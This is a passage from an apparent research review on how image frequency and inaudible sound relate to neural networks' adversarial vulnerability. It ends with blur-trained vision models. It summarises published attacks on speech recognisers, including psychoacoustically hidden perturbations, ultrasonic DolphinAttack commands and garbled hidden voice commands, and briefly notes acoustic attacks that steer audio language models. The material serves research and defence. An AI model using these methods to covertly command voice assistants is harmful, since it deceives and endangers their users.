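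To separate the effects of folding and smoothing, researchers could train two networks, one that blurs the signal just before each downsampling step and one that blurs it just after. The filters in both would weaken genuine coarse waves equally. Both networks would smooth the picture, but only the first would remove fine waves before they folded. If the two were equally robust, the gains in robustness would come from the smoothing.

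## What learning order and architecture contribute

According to Wang and colleagues, networks use fine detail because it helps them predict labels. A network's design and the way it learns could also affect how much of that detail it uses, whatever the labels are. Possible influences include downsampling, the order in which a network learns patterns, and the small kernels of convolutional networks. The last two bear on premise 2, but researchers who write about learning order use "frequency" in two senses, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

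### The frequency of an image and of a function

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, distinguish image frequency from response frequency. Image frequency, or spatial frequency, is how fast brightness changes across a picture. Response frequency is a property of the model, and it is high if the model's output rises and falls many times while the picture changes steadily in one direction.

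A model can have a low response frequency and still depend on the finest detail. Let u be a checkerboard pattern that alternates at every pixel, and let the model's output be

$$f(x)=\sum_{m,n}u[m,n]\,x[m,n]$$

This model uses only the highest image frequency in the picture, but its output grows at a constant rate as the checkerboard gets stronger, so it is about as smooth as a function can be. Conversely, the function sin(1000x̄), where x̄ is a picture's average brightness from 0 to 1, uses only the lowest image frequency but goes through about 159 cycles between black and white.

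Even authors who distinguish the two senses of frequency may later combine them. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) defines both senses, then states that networks learn low frequencies before high ones in both, citing Wang and colleagues for image frequency.

### Spectral bias

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, ranging from 5 to 50 cycles in steps of 5. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. This tendency to fit slowly varying functions first is called spectral bias. Xu and colleagues found the same order on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by averaging the labels of neighbouring pictures to separate the smooth part of the function from the rest. According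 to *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), the effect appears with many network designs, error measures and training methods.

The input in the sine-wave experiment was a single number, so it had no image frequency. Spectral bias also does not imply a preference for coarse image content. Swapping the coarse and fine waves in every photograph would not change the distances between photographs, so a function that varied slowly over the original photographs would have an equally slow counterpart over the swapped ones. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, would learn both sets equally fast under plain gradient descent if its random starting weights favoured no direction.

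The link between the two senses has to come from the data or the architecture. In photographs, the obvious candidate is the weakness of fine waves. Suppose a wave has strength +a in every cat picture and −a in every dog picture. To swing fully from "dog" to "cat", the output has to complete half a cycle over a distance of 2a, which takes a response frequency of about

$$\frac{1}{4a}$$

In photographs, amplitude a falls roughly as 1/f, so a wave at 12 cycles per image needs about six times the response frequency of an equally predictive wave at 2 cycles. Spectral bias would then delay learning of the finer wave because it is fainter. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) does not cover this effect because its theory assumes uniformly distributed data, in which all waves are equally strong.

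Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, varied the two frequencies separately. They added noise to the CIFAR-10 training labels and made it rise and fall with the strength of one chosen grating in the picture. This let them fix the response frequency of the noise and change only the grating. Their convolutional network learned the noise most readily when the grating was coarse. They suggest three possible causes: how densely the training pictures cover each direction in input space, the weakness of fine waves in photographs, and convolution itself. The experiment doesn't separate these. Photographs may differ so little in the strength of a fine grating that the noise covers only a small part of a cycle, which would leave the network little to learn.

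### When training picks up fine detail

Wang and colleagues directly tested the order in which networks learn image frequencies. They trained one 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Throughout training, they tested both networks on low-pass filtered copies of the training pictures.

After one pass through the training set with correct labels, the network classified about 40 percent of the copies correctly, even with a cutoff of r = 4, which leaves little more than blobs. With shuffled labels, it learned almost nothing that helped it classify those copies, and it needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network trained normally learns coarse patterns first and adds fine ones later to raise training accuracy, while a memorising network treats the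 two alike.

The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less secure because a network that has memorised exact pictures may fail on any altered copy, whichever frequencies are missing. Changing the coarse waves by the same amount would be a useful control. Shuffling the labels also changes the response frequency, since similar pictures can now have different labels and the output has to change quickly between them.

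As for why coarse patterns come first, Wang and colleagues conjecture that they generalise better, because people chose the labels, and that following them therefore reduces the error fastest. But gradient descent responds only to errors on the training pictures, which their networks also learned to label well from fine detail alone. Amplitude offers a simpler explanation. Take a linear model that multiplies the strength of each wave by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose wave k has strength a_k y in a picture with label y = ±1, so all waves predict the label equally well. Starting from zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to a_k, and the wave's contribution to the score becomes

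$$\eta\,a_k\cdot a_k y=\eta\,a_k^2\,y$$

where η sets the size of the step. Under the 1/f law, a wave at 2 cycles per image contributes 36 times as much as one at 12. The model is linear throughout, so the order doesn't even require spectral bias.

If this is right, coarse-first learning should disappear when fine detail best distinguishes the classes. Shunxin Wang and colleagues found this with artificial datasets whose classes differed in chosen frequency bands. Their networks first learned whichever frequencies were most distinctive, low or high.

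Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) found the same progression in the perturbations that fool a network. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, they attacked an 18-layer network at several stages of training on CIFAR-10. Early perturbations were large and mostly low-frequency, and later ones were smaller and higher in frequency. The researchers connect this result to Xu and colleagues' principle, but it concerns image frequency, so it fits Wang and colleagues' experiment more closely.

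### Why small kernels might favour fine detail

Ortega Caro and colleagues' main argument concerns convolution. The narrower a filter is in space, the wider its spectrum must be. For a bell-shaped filter with a standard deviation of σ pixels, the spectrum is also bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_f=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma}\ \text{cycles per pixel}$$

A small kernel can't select a few coarse waves and reject the rest. To tell two similar frequencies apart, a filter has to cover enough of the picture for the waves to drift out of step. In a 32-pixel picture, waves of 1 and 2 cycles per image both look nearly flat within three pixels. At that picture size, a filter with σ = 1 has a spectrum about 5 cycles per image wide, while one with σ = 8 has a spectrum about 0.6 wide.

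However, a broad spectrum isn't necessarily a high-frequency one. A three-pixel kernel with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ is as local as kernels usually get, yet it suppresses fine detail. Ortega Caro and colleagues offer a proof that narrower filters push a linear network's overall response towards high frequencies, but it wrongly assumes that the low-frequency share of several filters in a row is at most the product of their separate shares. For example, a filter that passes a coarse wave at full strength and a fine one at half strength puts 80 percent of the energy in the coarse wave. Under that assumption, the coarse share after two such filters would be at most 64 percent, but it is actually 94 percent, because the fine wave is then at a quarter of its strength. The argument makes the bias plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

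The researchers compared four designs on CIFAR-10: fully connected networks, convolutional networks with kernels as wide as the picture, convolutional networks with small kernels, and locally connected networks, which have small windows but separate weights at each position. Perturbations for the small-kernel networks had the most high-frequency energy, especially in deeper networks. Those for the locally connected networks had much less, so the effect required both small windows and reusing the same weights across the picture. In another test, with kernels from 3 to 32 pixels wide, the learned weights had a larger share of high-frequency energy when the kernels were smaller.

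The researchers also planted a class-specific signal at low, medium or high frequencies in both the training and test images. The table shows the accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers. Without a planted signal, linear networks are about 35 to 41 percent accurate.

| Design | Low-frequency signal | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Picture-wide kernels | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
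| Locally connected | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Small kernels | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

The planted signals were much weaker at high frequencies, so only comparisons within a column are fair. Those comparisons are the best evidence that architecture matters. All four designs are linear and can in principle compute the same functions, so the differences must come from which functions the networks learn in training. With one hidden layer instead of three, the small-kernel network scored only 53.6 percent on the high-frequency signal, so depth contributes a great deal.

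The bias also needs data in which fine detail is useful. On MNIST, where it is of little use, the perturbation spectra didn't differ between architectures. Changing the architecture didn't make networks safe from attack either. With a limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel, attacks succeeded at least 99.7 percent of the time on all 18 networks listed, including those with low-frequency perturbations. Small kernels may therefore help explain which frequencies an attack uses, but not why it works.

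### Convolutional networks and transformers

In a transformer's self-attention, each patch's new value is a weighted average of values from all the patches:

$$z_j=\sum_i p_{ij}\,v_i,\qquad p_{ij}\geq 0,\quad \sum_i p_{ij}=1$$

Self-attention computes weighted averages, which tend to smooth a signal. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, measured feature maps, the grids of values that pass between layers, and found that self-attention usually weakened their high frequencies while convolution strengthened them. The early layers were an exception. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter and that other common components only slow the loss of high frequencies.

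A transformer that smooths between patches may still use fine detail, because the frequencies in its feature map are different from those in the image. The feature map is a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers that encodes the fine detail inside it. In a picture of a grass field, every patch could have a similar list, so averaging the lists would preserve the texture.

When Park and Kim added noise to pictures in narrow frequency bands, a convolutional network was harmed most by high-frequency noise and a transformer by low-frequency noise. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that removing high frequencies from ImageNet pictures hurts convolutional networks more than transformers. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), a standard transformer, ViT-B, did better than a convolutional network on pictures with only low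 frequencies and worse on pictures with only high frequencies. Transformers also differed from one another. Three newer ones, some with convolution-like operations or grids of several sizes, matched ViT-B on the low-frequency pictures and beat it on the high-frequency ones.

Ortega Caro and colleagues found lower-frequency perturbations for transformers than for an 18-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They stopped training the convolutional network early, at about 80 percent accuracy, to match the transformers. Early stopping can't explain the gap because, by their own results, it should have lowered the convolutional network's perturbation frequencies. A transformer's first step is a convolution that normally applies the same weights to every patch. When they gave each patch position its own weights, the perturbations moved to still lower frequencies, as the small-kernel account predicts.

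Chen and colleagues compared four convolutional networks with three transformers. They attacked each complete picture, then low-pass filtered the attacked and clean versions with a gradually rising cutoff. At low cutoffs, the convolutional networks were almost equally accurate on both versions. As the cutoff rose, their accuracy on attacked pictures climbed to about 40 percent and then fell to zero. The transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked pictures at low cutoffs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacks work through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and through low and middle frequencies in transformers. The pattern held for four attacks and three datasets.

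The low-frequency end of this comparison is hard to interpret. Even without an attack, Krishnamachari and colleagues' ordinary convolutional network failed on most heavily low-passed CIFAR-10 pictures. If Chen and colleagues' convolutional networks did similarly badly, an attack had little accuracy to remove, so a small gap between clean and attacked accuracy doesn't show that the attack's low-frequency part was harmless. A transformer that copes better with blurred pictures has more accuracy to lose, so its gap can be larger.

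Input size could also have shifted the result. Chen and colleagues don't report the size of the pictures they gave the three transformers, one of which, ViT-B/16, normally takes 224-pixel pictures. If they enlarged the 32-pixel CIFAR-10 pictures to that size, all of the original detail along each row would lie in the lowest seventh of the frequency range. An attack on that detail would then look low-frequency, even though the same detail reaches the top of the range at the original size.

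### How far data and recipe explain the difference

Transformers and convolutional networks often differ in training data, augmentation and size as well as in architecture. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compares them under a shared training set-up. Transformers were no more robust to adversarial attacks once convolutional networks adopted parts of their training recipe. Transformers remained more robust on unusual pictures, including those in ImageNet-C, an advantage the study attributes to self-attention. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether a shared recipe would also remove the difference in which frequencies the networks rely on.

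Training choices can change how much fine detail a given architecture uses. Of the five optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) that Wang and colleagues tried, only plain stochastic gradient descent made their network pick up markedly more high-frequency detail. Larger batches, which use more pictures for each weight change, made it less sensitive to that detail. Mix-up, which is common in transformer training, made their convolutional network respond more to high frequencies, so not every part of the way transformers are trained favours low frequencies.

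Comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks don't all agree. In Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper's tests, an ordinary small transformer identified about twice as many high-passed pictures as an ordinary ResNet-50. The usual contrast between the two families therefore isn't a fixed property of self-attention and convolution.

The training data probably matter more than learning order or architecture. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in their training images, the frequencies at which convolutional networks were easiest to fool largely moved with them. The match wasn't exact, and the remaining difference may be due to the architecture. Repeating the experiment with transformers, using the same images, input size and training recipe for both types of network, would measure the architecture's effect directly.

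## Masked and inaudible sound in speech recognition

The argument about fine image detail can also be made about sound. A speech recogniser, which turns recorded speech into text, receives the whole sound wave, including sounds that no listener would notice. If attacks work because the recogniser uses those sounds, removing them before recognition should stop the attacks. Sound allows a better test of this idea than images do. The contrast sensitivity function covers only faint patterns on a plain background, whereas models of hearing also predict how one sound hides another. MP3 compression uses these predictions to select which parts of a recording to discard.

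### What the ear misses

People hear sounds from about 20 Hz (cycles per second) to 20 kHz (20,000 Hz), and the upper limit falls with age. Sound level is measured in decibels (dB), where an increase of 10 dB means ten times the energy. The absolute hearing threshold is the lowest level people can hear at each frequency with no other sound. This threshold is lowest at a few kilohertz and rises towards both ends of the range, so hearing, like contrast sensitivity, is best at middle frequencies.

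One sound raises the hearing threshold for others, an effect known as masking. The inner ear separates sound into frequency ranges called critical bands, and a sound mostly hides others in or near its own band. Fletcher's work on these bands is the origin of critical band masking in vision. The Bark scale measures frequency in critical bands, with 24 of them between 20 Hz and 16 kHz. Masking also extends over time, because after a loud sound the ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover its sensitivity at that frequency. A loud sound can also hide a faint one that comes just before it, though this effect is much weaker.

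To compress a recording, an MP3 encoder cuts it into short frames and measures the energy at each frequency. It estimates how much each strong component raises the threshold of hearing at nearby frequencies, then combines these effects with the threshold in silence. The result is the masking threshold, the level below which a listener shouldn't notice an added sound. The encoder can store the recording less precisely as long as the rounding errors stay below that level.

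Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a simple version of the calculation. A tone of level L, at position b₀ on the Bark scale, raises the threshold at position b to

$$T(b)=L-6.025-0.275\,b_0-\begin{cases}27\,(b_0-b) & b\le b_0\\ \big(27-0.37\max(L-40,0)\big)(b-b_0) & b>b_0\end{cases}$$

The formula subtracts less above the tone than below it when L is over 40 dB, so a loud tone hides more of what lies above it. If Q is the threshold in silence and T₁, T₂ and so on are the contributions of the strong components, the masking threshold is

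$$\theta=10\log_{10}\Big(10^{Q/10}+\sum_j 10^{T_j/10}\Big)$$

As an example, take a loud tone of 60 dB at 1,000 Hz and a faint tone of 30 dB at another frequency. The formulas give these thresholds for the faint tone:

| Frequency of the faint tone | Threshold in silence | Threshold beside the loud tone | Audible beside the loud tone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 Hz | 4 dB | 34 dB | No |
| 1,100 Hz | 3 dB | 40 dB | No |
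| 1,500 Hz | 2 dB | 4 dB | Yes |
| 3,000 Hz | −5 dB | −5 dB | Yes |

The faint tone at 1,100 Hz is 27 dB above its threshold and easy to hear when played alone. The loud tone raises that threshold, so the faint tone is 10 dB below it and inaudible when the two play together, even though its frequency and level haven't changed. No fixed frequency filter can reproduce this effect, because whether a listener hears a component depends on the rest of the sound.

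### Noise hidden under speech

Attackers can use the same calculation to find where a perturbation will go unheard. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) attacked Kaldi this way. Kaldi is a widely used recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model. They made it transcribe a sentence of their choice in up to 98 percent of attempts when the perturbation could exceed the hearing threshold by up to 40 dB. In the strictest setting, 91 percent of attempts on music succeeded.

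To test intelligibility, Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 people to transcribe original and altered recordings. They scored the answers by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text. The rate was 12.59 percent for the originals and 12.61 percent for the altered versions, and nobody understood the hidden sentences. But in a second test, where people compared the recordings directly, they usually rated the originals higher, so people could often hear the changes.

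Qin and colleagues hid their perturbations better. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser that uses a neural network from start to finish, and obtained the sentence they wanted in all 1,000 attempts. They also ran listening tests online, with an earlier attack for comparison that limited only the size of the change:

| Listeners' response | Unaltered recording | Masked perturbation | Earlier attack |
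|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Judged it identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Picked the original as more natural | 50% (chance) | 66% | 82% |

People who heard one recording alone rarely noticed the masked perturbation, but they did somewhat better than chance when they could compare it with the original. The masked attacks failed completely when the researchers simulated room echoes. A version designed to survive echoes worked about half the time, but listeners heard noise in 83 percent of those recordings, compared with 6 percent of unaltered ones.

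The standard masking thresholds are evidently a little too high, so Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) lowered them by 12 dB in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* and included masking over time. They attacked four neural networks that remove background noise from speech and made all of them produce gibberish, although the attack failed more often on one than on the others. In a test of the other three, 15 audio professionals could still understand the altered input but almost nothing of the output. When asked to match a recording to the original or the altered version, they were right 59 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the test had few listeners and only 12 pairs of recordings, so some people may well have heard the perturbations.

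Speech recognition networks react to masked perturbations that people miss, but this doesn't show that frequency is the reason. The masking threshold is highest near the strongest parts of the speech, so the hidden noise can be at frequencies that people hear well and use to understand words.

Attacks on speech recognisers are harder when the perturbation must be inaudible. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) attacked Kaldi with and without the requirement to stay below the masking threshold. Out of 50 recordings each of speech, birdsong and music, the unrestricted attack succeeded on 50, 50 and 45 respectively, and the masked attack on 37, 5 and 3. Attackers keep perturbations inaudible to avoid notice, not because recognisers are especially vulnerable to sound that people can't hear.

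### Ultrasound and the microphone

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sent voice commands to phones and other devices using only sound above 20 kHz. The devices filter out ultrasound before recognition, but only after the microphone has picked it up. A microphone's output isn't exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it, and this distortion creates new frequencies, as the nonlinearities inside a network do. Some of these frequencies fall in the range of speech, so the filter doesn't remove them.

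The commands worked on nearly all of the 16 devices and 7 recognition systems tested. Success depended much more on the hardware than on the recogniser. Results varied widely among devices running Apple's Siri, and the iPhone 6 Plus microphone resisted the commands well.

In these attacks, the recogniser received ordinary speech frequencies and transcribed them correctly. A person who played back the digital recording would probably have heard the command too. Because it is the microphone that responds to ultrasound, the attack isn't evidence about whether networks use inaudible detail, and the same is true of attacks on image-resizing software. A microphone that blocks ultrasound would remove the cause, but retraining the recogniser would not. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) reports that near-ultrasonic sound can also reach language models that accept spoken requests, so the hardware problem persists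 in newer products.

### Commands that people hear as noise

Some attacks don't hide the sound at all. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, garbled commands so that they kept the features a recogniser needs and lost much of what people use to understand speech. They played the results to two phones running Google's recogniser and asked people online to transcribe them. The table gives the share of attempts in which the phones or the people got the command right:

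| Command | Phones, normal | People, normal | Phones, garbled | People, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 89% | 95% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 69% | 45% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 87% | 40% | 94% |

The method failed in the last row. The researchers had thought the garbled "Call 911" was unintelligible, but people understood it better than the normal version. Because the researchers already knew the words, it was hard for them to judge what a stranger would hear. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, likewise warn that their garbled commands become understandable once a listener knows the text.

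Carlini and colleagues used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser, to produce a command that it recognised in 82 of 100 attempts. Only one of 377 human transcriptions of such commands had the right meaning. When the researchers placed a garbled phrase between two spoken ones, only 24 percent of people tried to transcribe the garbled phrase.

People can hear the sound but don't understand it as speech, while the recogniser transcribes it as words. A filter that removed inaudible sound would therefore let it through. The effect isn't specific to neural networks, because the version of Sphinx in the experiment used older statistical methods. The recogniser reduces each short slice of sound to a few numbers, and many sounds that don't resemble speech to a person can produce numbers similar to those for speech.

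Recognisers can also produce words from noise without an attack. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, on 1,810 recordings of room tone, music and other sounds without speech. Whisper often produced plausible sentences.

### Removing what people can't hear

*Imperio* (2019), which describes attacks that survive playback in real rooms, suggested that recognisers should use only the perceptible parts of a sound. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested this idea, which is premise 4 applied to hearing. Their system, Dompteur, computes the masking threshold for each recording, deletes every component below it and passes the rest to Kaldi. A band-pass filter also removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. They retrained Kaldi on filtered speech, because otherwise the filtered test recordings would have been unfamiliar to it.

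The word error rates were:

| Test recordings | Ordinary Kaldi | Retrained, masking filter only | Retrained, both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.90% | 6.20% | 6.33% |
| Inaudible sound removed | 8.74% | 6.50% | 6.10% |

The retrained recognisers made only slightly more errors than ordinary Kaldi did on complete recordings, so a recogniser needs little of the information in inaudible sound. But ordinary Kaldi's error rate rose by almost half when that sound was missing. Jo and Bengio found the same pattern with fine detail in images.

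Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that ordinary Kaldi relies heavily on inaudible sound. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the altered input was unfamiliar to the network, as it was with filtered pictures. Kaldi's network also works with the logarithm of each component's strength, so deleting a component may produce an extreme value instead of a slightly smaller one. The small differences between the retrained versions mean little, because each result is the best of three training runs, measured on only 333 sentences.

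They then tried attacks that took the filters into account. They also made the masking filter stricter, so it deleted sounds up to 14 dB above the human threshold. The last column below compares the energy of the speech with that of the perturbation in successful attacks. A lower number means a louder perturbation, and a negative number means the perturbation has more energy than the speech.

| System under attack | Successes out of 50 | Speech level minus perturbation level |
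|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, unrestricted attack | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked attack | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Filter at the human threshold | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filter 6 dB above the threshold | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Filter 9 dB above the threshold | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Filter 12 dB above the threshold | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Filter 14 dB above the threshold | 0 | – |

Every attack still succeeded when the filter was set at the human threshold to remove sound that people can't hear. The filter did make the perturbations easier to notice. They were about 5 dB louder than masked perturbations, but only 2.4 dB louder than those from an unrestricted attack on ordinary Kaldi.

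Attacks became rare only when the filter also removed sounds that people can hear. With the filter set 14 dB above the threshold, none of the 50 attempts succeeded, but the word error rate on normal speech rose to 7.83 percent. Because the filter no longer matched human hearing at that setting, such a match can't explain the resistance. The paper's main figure, that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise, compares masked attacks on ordinary Kaldi with attacks on Dompteur at the 12 dB setting. Only two attacks succeeded at that setting, so the average comes from two recordings.

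Dompteur can't guarantee that every successful perturbation will be audible. It deletes faint components of a sound but passes loud ones, along with any small changes to them. A 3 percent change in the strength of a 60 dB tone is probably inaudible, and the changed tone would still pass the filter. In one test, an attack failed every time against Dompteur, but the attacker had designed it for the system without the filter.

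To measure audibility, the researchers asked 355 people online to rate the quality of speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained the original, a deliberately noisy version, an attack on ordinary Kaldi and attacks on three versions of Dompteur. The differences between these versions explained about 77 percent of the variation in ratings. A large effect was almost certain because each set included the original and a deliberately noisy version, so this figure alone doesn't show how audible the attacks on Dompteur were. The noise levels are stronger evidence that those attacks were audible, at least for the stricter filters, where the perturbation had more energy than the speech.

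Making a perturbation clearly audible protects a user only if someone hears it and recognises it as a problem. Listeners may mistake it for a bad recording. Eisenhofer and colleagues say they eventually aim to make attacks require such large changes that a listener would hear the false sentence itself.

Narrowing the frequency range helped even less. Without the masking filter, a recogniser limited to 300–3,000 Hz had a word error rate of 6.40 percent, and 11 of 20 attacks on it succeeded, compared with 18 of 20 when the range was 300–7,000 Hz. But the successful perturbations were about equally loud in both cases, because the attacker had moved them into the remaining frequencies. Low-pass defences for images fail in a similar way.

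### Current recognisers and audio language models

Most of these experiments used older recognisers. Whisper was trained on far more varied recordings and copes well with everyday noise, but according to *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), it remains highly vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Robustness to ordinary distortion and robustness to attacks are therefore separate problems in speech recognition, as they are in image recognition.

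Audio language models, which answer questions about sound or follow spoken instructions, have the same weakness. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) found that a short added sound could influence such models even when its amplitude was limited to a very low level. A faint sound may still be audible if nothing masks it, because an amplitude limit doesn't model human hearing. The study nevertheless treats its limit as making the sound undetectable to people.

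*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) found that none of lossy compression, resampling or added noise reliably removed adversarial perturbations aimed at three audio language models, even though compression discards sound that listeners are unlikely to miss. The results depended strongly on the model and the type of processing. The attackers hadn't adapted their perturbations to the processing, so these tests probably overstate how well it would protect against attackers who did.

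There is less evidence on how much current recognisers rely on inaudible sound. *ufakzeka-kulak* (2026), a report on a small Turkish recogniser, gives a rough indication. Compressing the test recordings to 12,000 bits per second raised its word error rate by only 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points, while compressing them to 6,000 raised it by 5.2 to 8.0 points. Reducing them to telephone quality, which removes audible frequencies above 4 kHz, raised it by 3.7 to 4.9 points, so losing audible sound hurt accuracy more than the milder compression did. Compression doesn't remove exactly what people can't hear, so repeating Dompteur's filtering test on Whisper or an audio language model would give a clearer answer.

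Masked perturbations also have a protective use. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) adds them to a person's recordings to stop speech-synthesis systems from cloning the voice.

### Where the parallel with vision breaks

Speech recognisers usually receive sound sampled 16,000 times a second, which contains nothing above 8 kHz. People can hear more than an octave higher, so recognisers receive a narrower range of frequencies than their users can hear. People miss some of the sound in this range because it is too faint or masked by something louder. They miss fine detail in pictures on an ordinary screen largely for the same reasons.

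A small limit per pixel on the size of a perturbation usually makes it hard to see, but a constant limit in sound lets noise continue through pauses and quiet passages, where nothing masks it. This may be why listeners noticed the earlier attack so often in Qin and colleagues' tests.

A visual version of Dompteur would need to apply the contrast sensitivity function and also estimate what is visible in each part of each picture, including how strong patterns hide fainter ones nearby. It would also have to assume a viewing distance, much as audio researchers assume a playback volume. Qin and colleagues, for example, set the strongest component of each recording to 96 dB. If someone played the recording louder, sounds below the model's threshold of hearing in silence could become audible.

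## Giving networks a human-like frequency filter

If premise 4 is right, networks that filter their input as people do should stop failing on perturbed images. For sound, filtering at the human hearing threshold stopped none of the attacks on Dompteur. Vision researchers have blurred pictures before a network receives them, trained networks on blurred pictures, and trained networks to imitate brains, whose neurons already receive filtered input. Some researchers measured resistance to attacks and others measured how closely a network's mistakes match people's, and the two measures lead to different conclusions.

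### Imitating mouse and monkey brains

Networks become more robust when researchers train them to imitate brain activity as well as to classify pictures. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, suspected that this works partly by making networks favour low frequencies. They trained one network both to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures and to represent two pictures similarly if neurons in visual area V1 of mice responded to them similarly. They trained another both to classify TinyImageNet pictures and to predict the responses of monkey V1 neurons.

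To find out which frequencies the networks favoured, the researchers built hybrid images, which take everything below a mixing frequency from one picture and everything above it from a picture of another class. When the mixing frequency is low, a network usually names the picture that supplied the fine detail. The reversal frequency is the point at which it is equally likely to name either picture, so a network that favours coarse content has a lower one. The table converts the results to cycles per image:

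| Network | Average change per pixel needed to fool it, in steps out of 255 | Reversal frequency |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1.34 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, mouse-guided | 3.09 | 5.9 |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary | 1.93 | 13.6 |
| TinyImageNet, monkey-guided | 2.64 | 12.0 |

Mouse guidance produced the larger shift in the perturbation spectrum and the larger gain in robustness. Li and colleagues note that mouse V1 neurons prefer about 2.7 cycles per image at the size the mice saw, compared with 16.3 for the monkeys, which fits a frequency explanation. But the monkey-guided network tolerated 37 percent larger changes than its ordinary counterpart, even though its perturbation spectrum hardly moved. The researchers suspect that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that aren't low-frequency. The larger gain also came from an animal whose vision is much blurrier than ours, which fits poorly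 with premise 4, though the two networks differed in too many ways for a strict comparison.

Networks that other groups had made robust without brain data leaned towards low frequencies too. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* likewise reports that the frequencies robust networks prefer are closer to those of macaque V1. To test whether the preference causes the robustness, Li and colleagues put a fixed blur in front of an 18-layer network. A Gaussian blur with a width of σ pixels multiplies the strength of a wave of f cycles per pixel by

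$$h(f)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$$

They used a blur with σ = 1.5 on CIFAR-10, which leaves 84 percent of a wave's amplitude at 2 cycles per image, 50 percent at 4 and 6 percent at 8. The blur weakens an attacker's waves by the same amounts, so to have the same effect as without the blur, a wave at 8 cycles per image has to be 16 times as strong, while a wave at 2 has to be only about 1.2 times as strong.

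The blurred network kept about 90 percent accuracy on clean pictures, and Li and colleagues describe it as about as robust as the other robust networks. They then varied the blur and plotted accuracy on CIFAR-10-C against reversal frequency. Both too much and too little blur lowered accuracy. Most of the adversarially trained networks lay near the resulting curve, so their frequency preference could account for much of their accuracy on corrupted pictures, but networks trained specifically to withstand corruptions did not fit it.

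The relationship was weaker on ImageNet, where adversarially trained networks had lower reversal frequencies than the ordinary network but did worse on corrupted pictures. A blur therefore reproduces much of the robustness on 32-pixel pictures but less of it on larger ones.

### Training on blurred pictures

A built-in blur removes much of the fine detail from both training and test pictures, while blur training changes only the training pictures. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional designs on greyscale ImageNet pictures. In their strong version, a fifth of the pictures were clear and the rest had one of four amounts of blur, the heaviest of which more than halved the strength of every wave above 6 cycles per image. A weak version kept most pictures clear and imitated how often objects are out of focus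 in daily life.

Strong blur training raised the shape bias above 60 percent and made the networks better at predicting activity in early visual areas. Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of 19 corruptions, including every kind of noise and blur. The strong version did not help with fog, snow or reduced contrast, a weakness that Yin and colleagues also found in noise-trained networks. Accuracy under a very weak PGD attack rose only from 13.6 to 19.6 percent.

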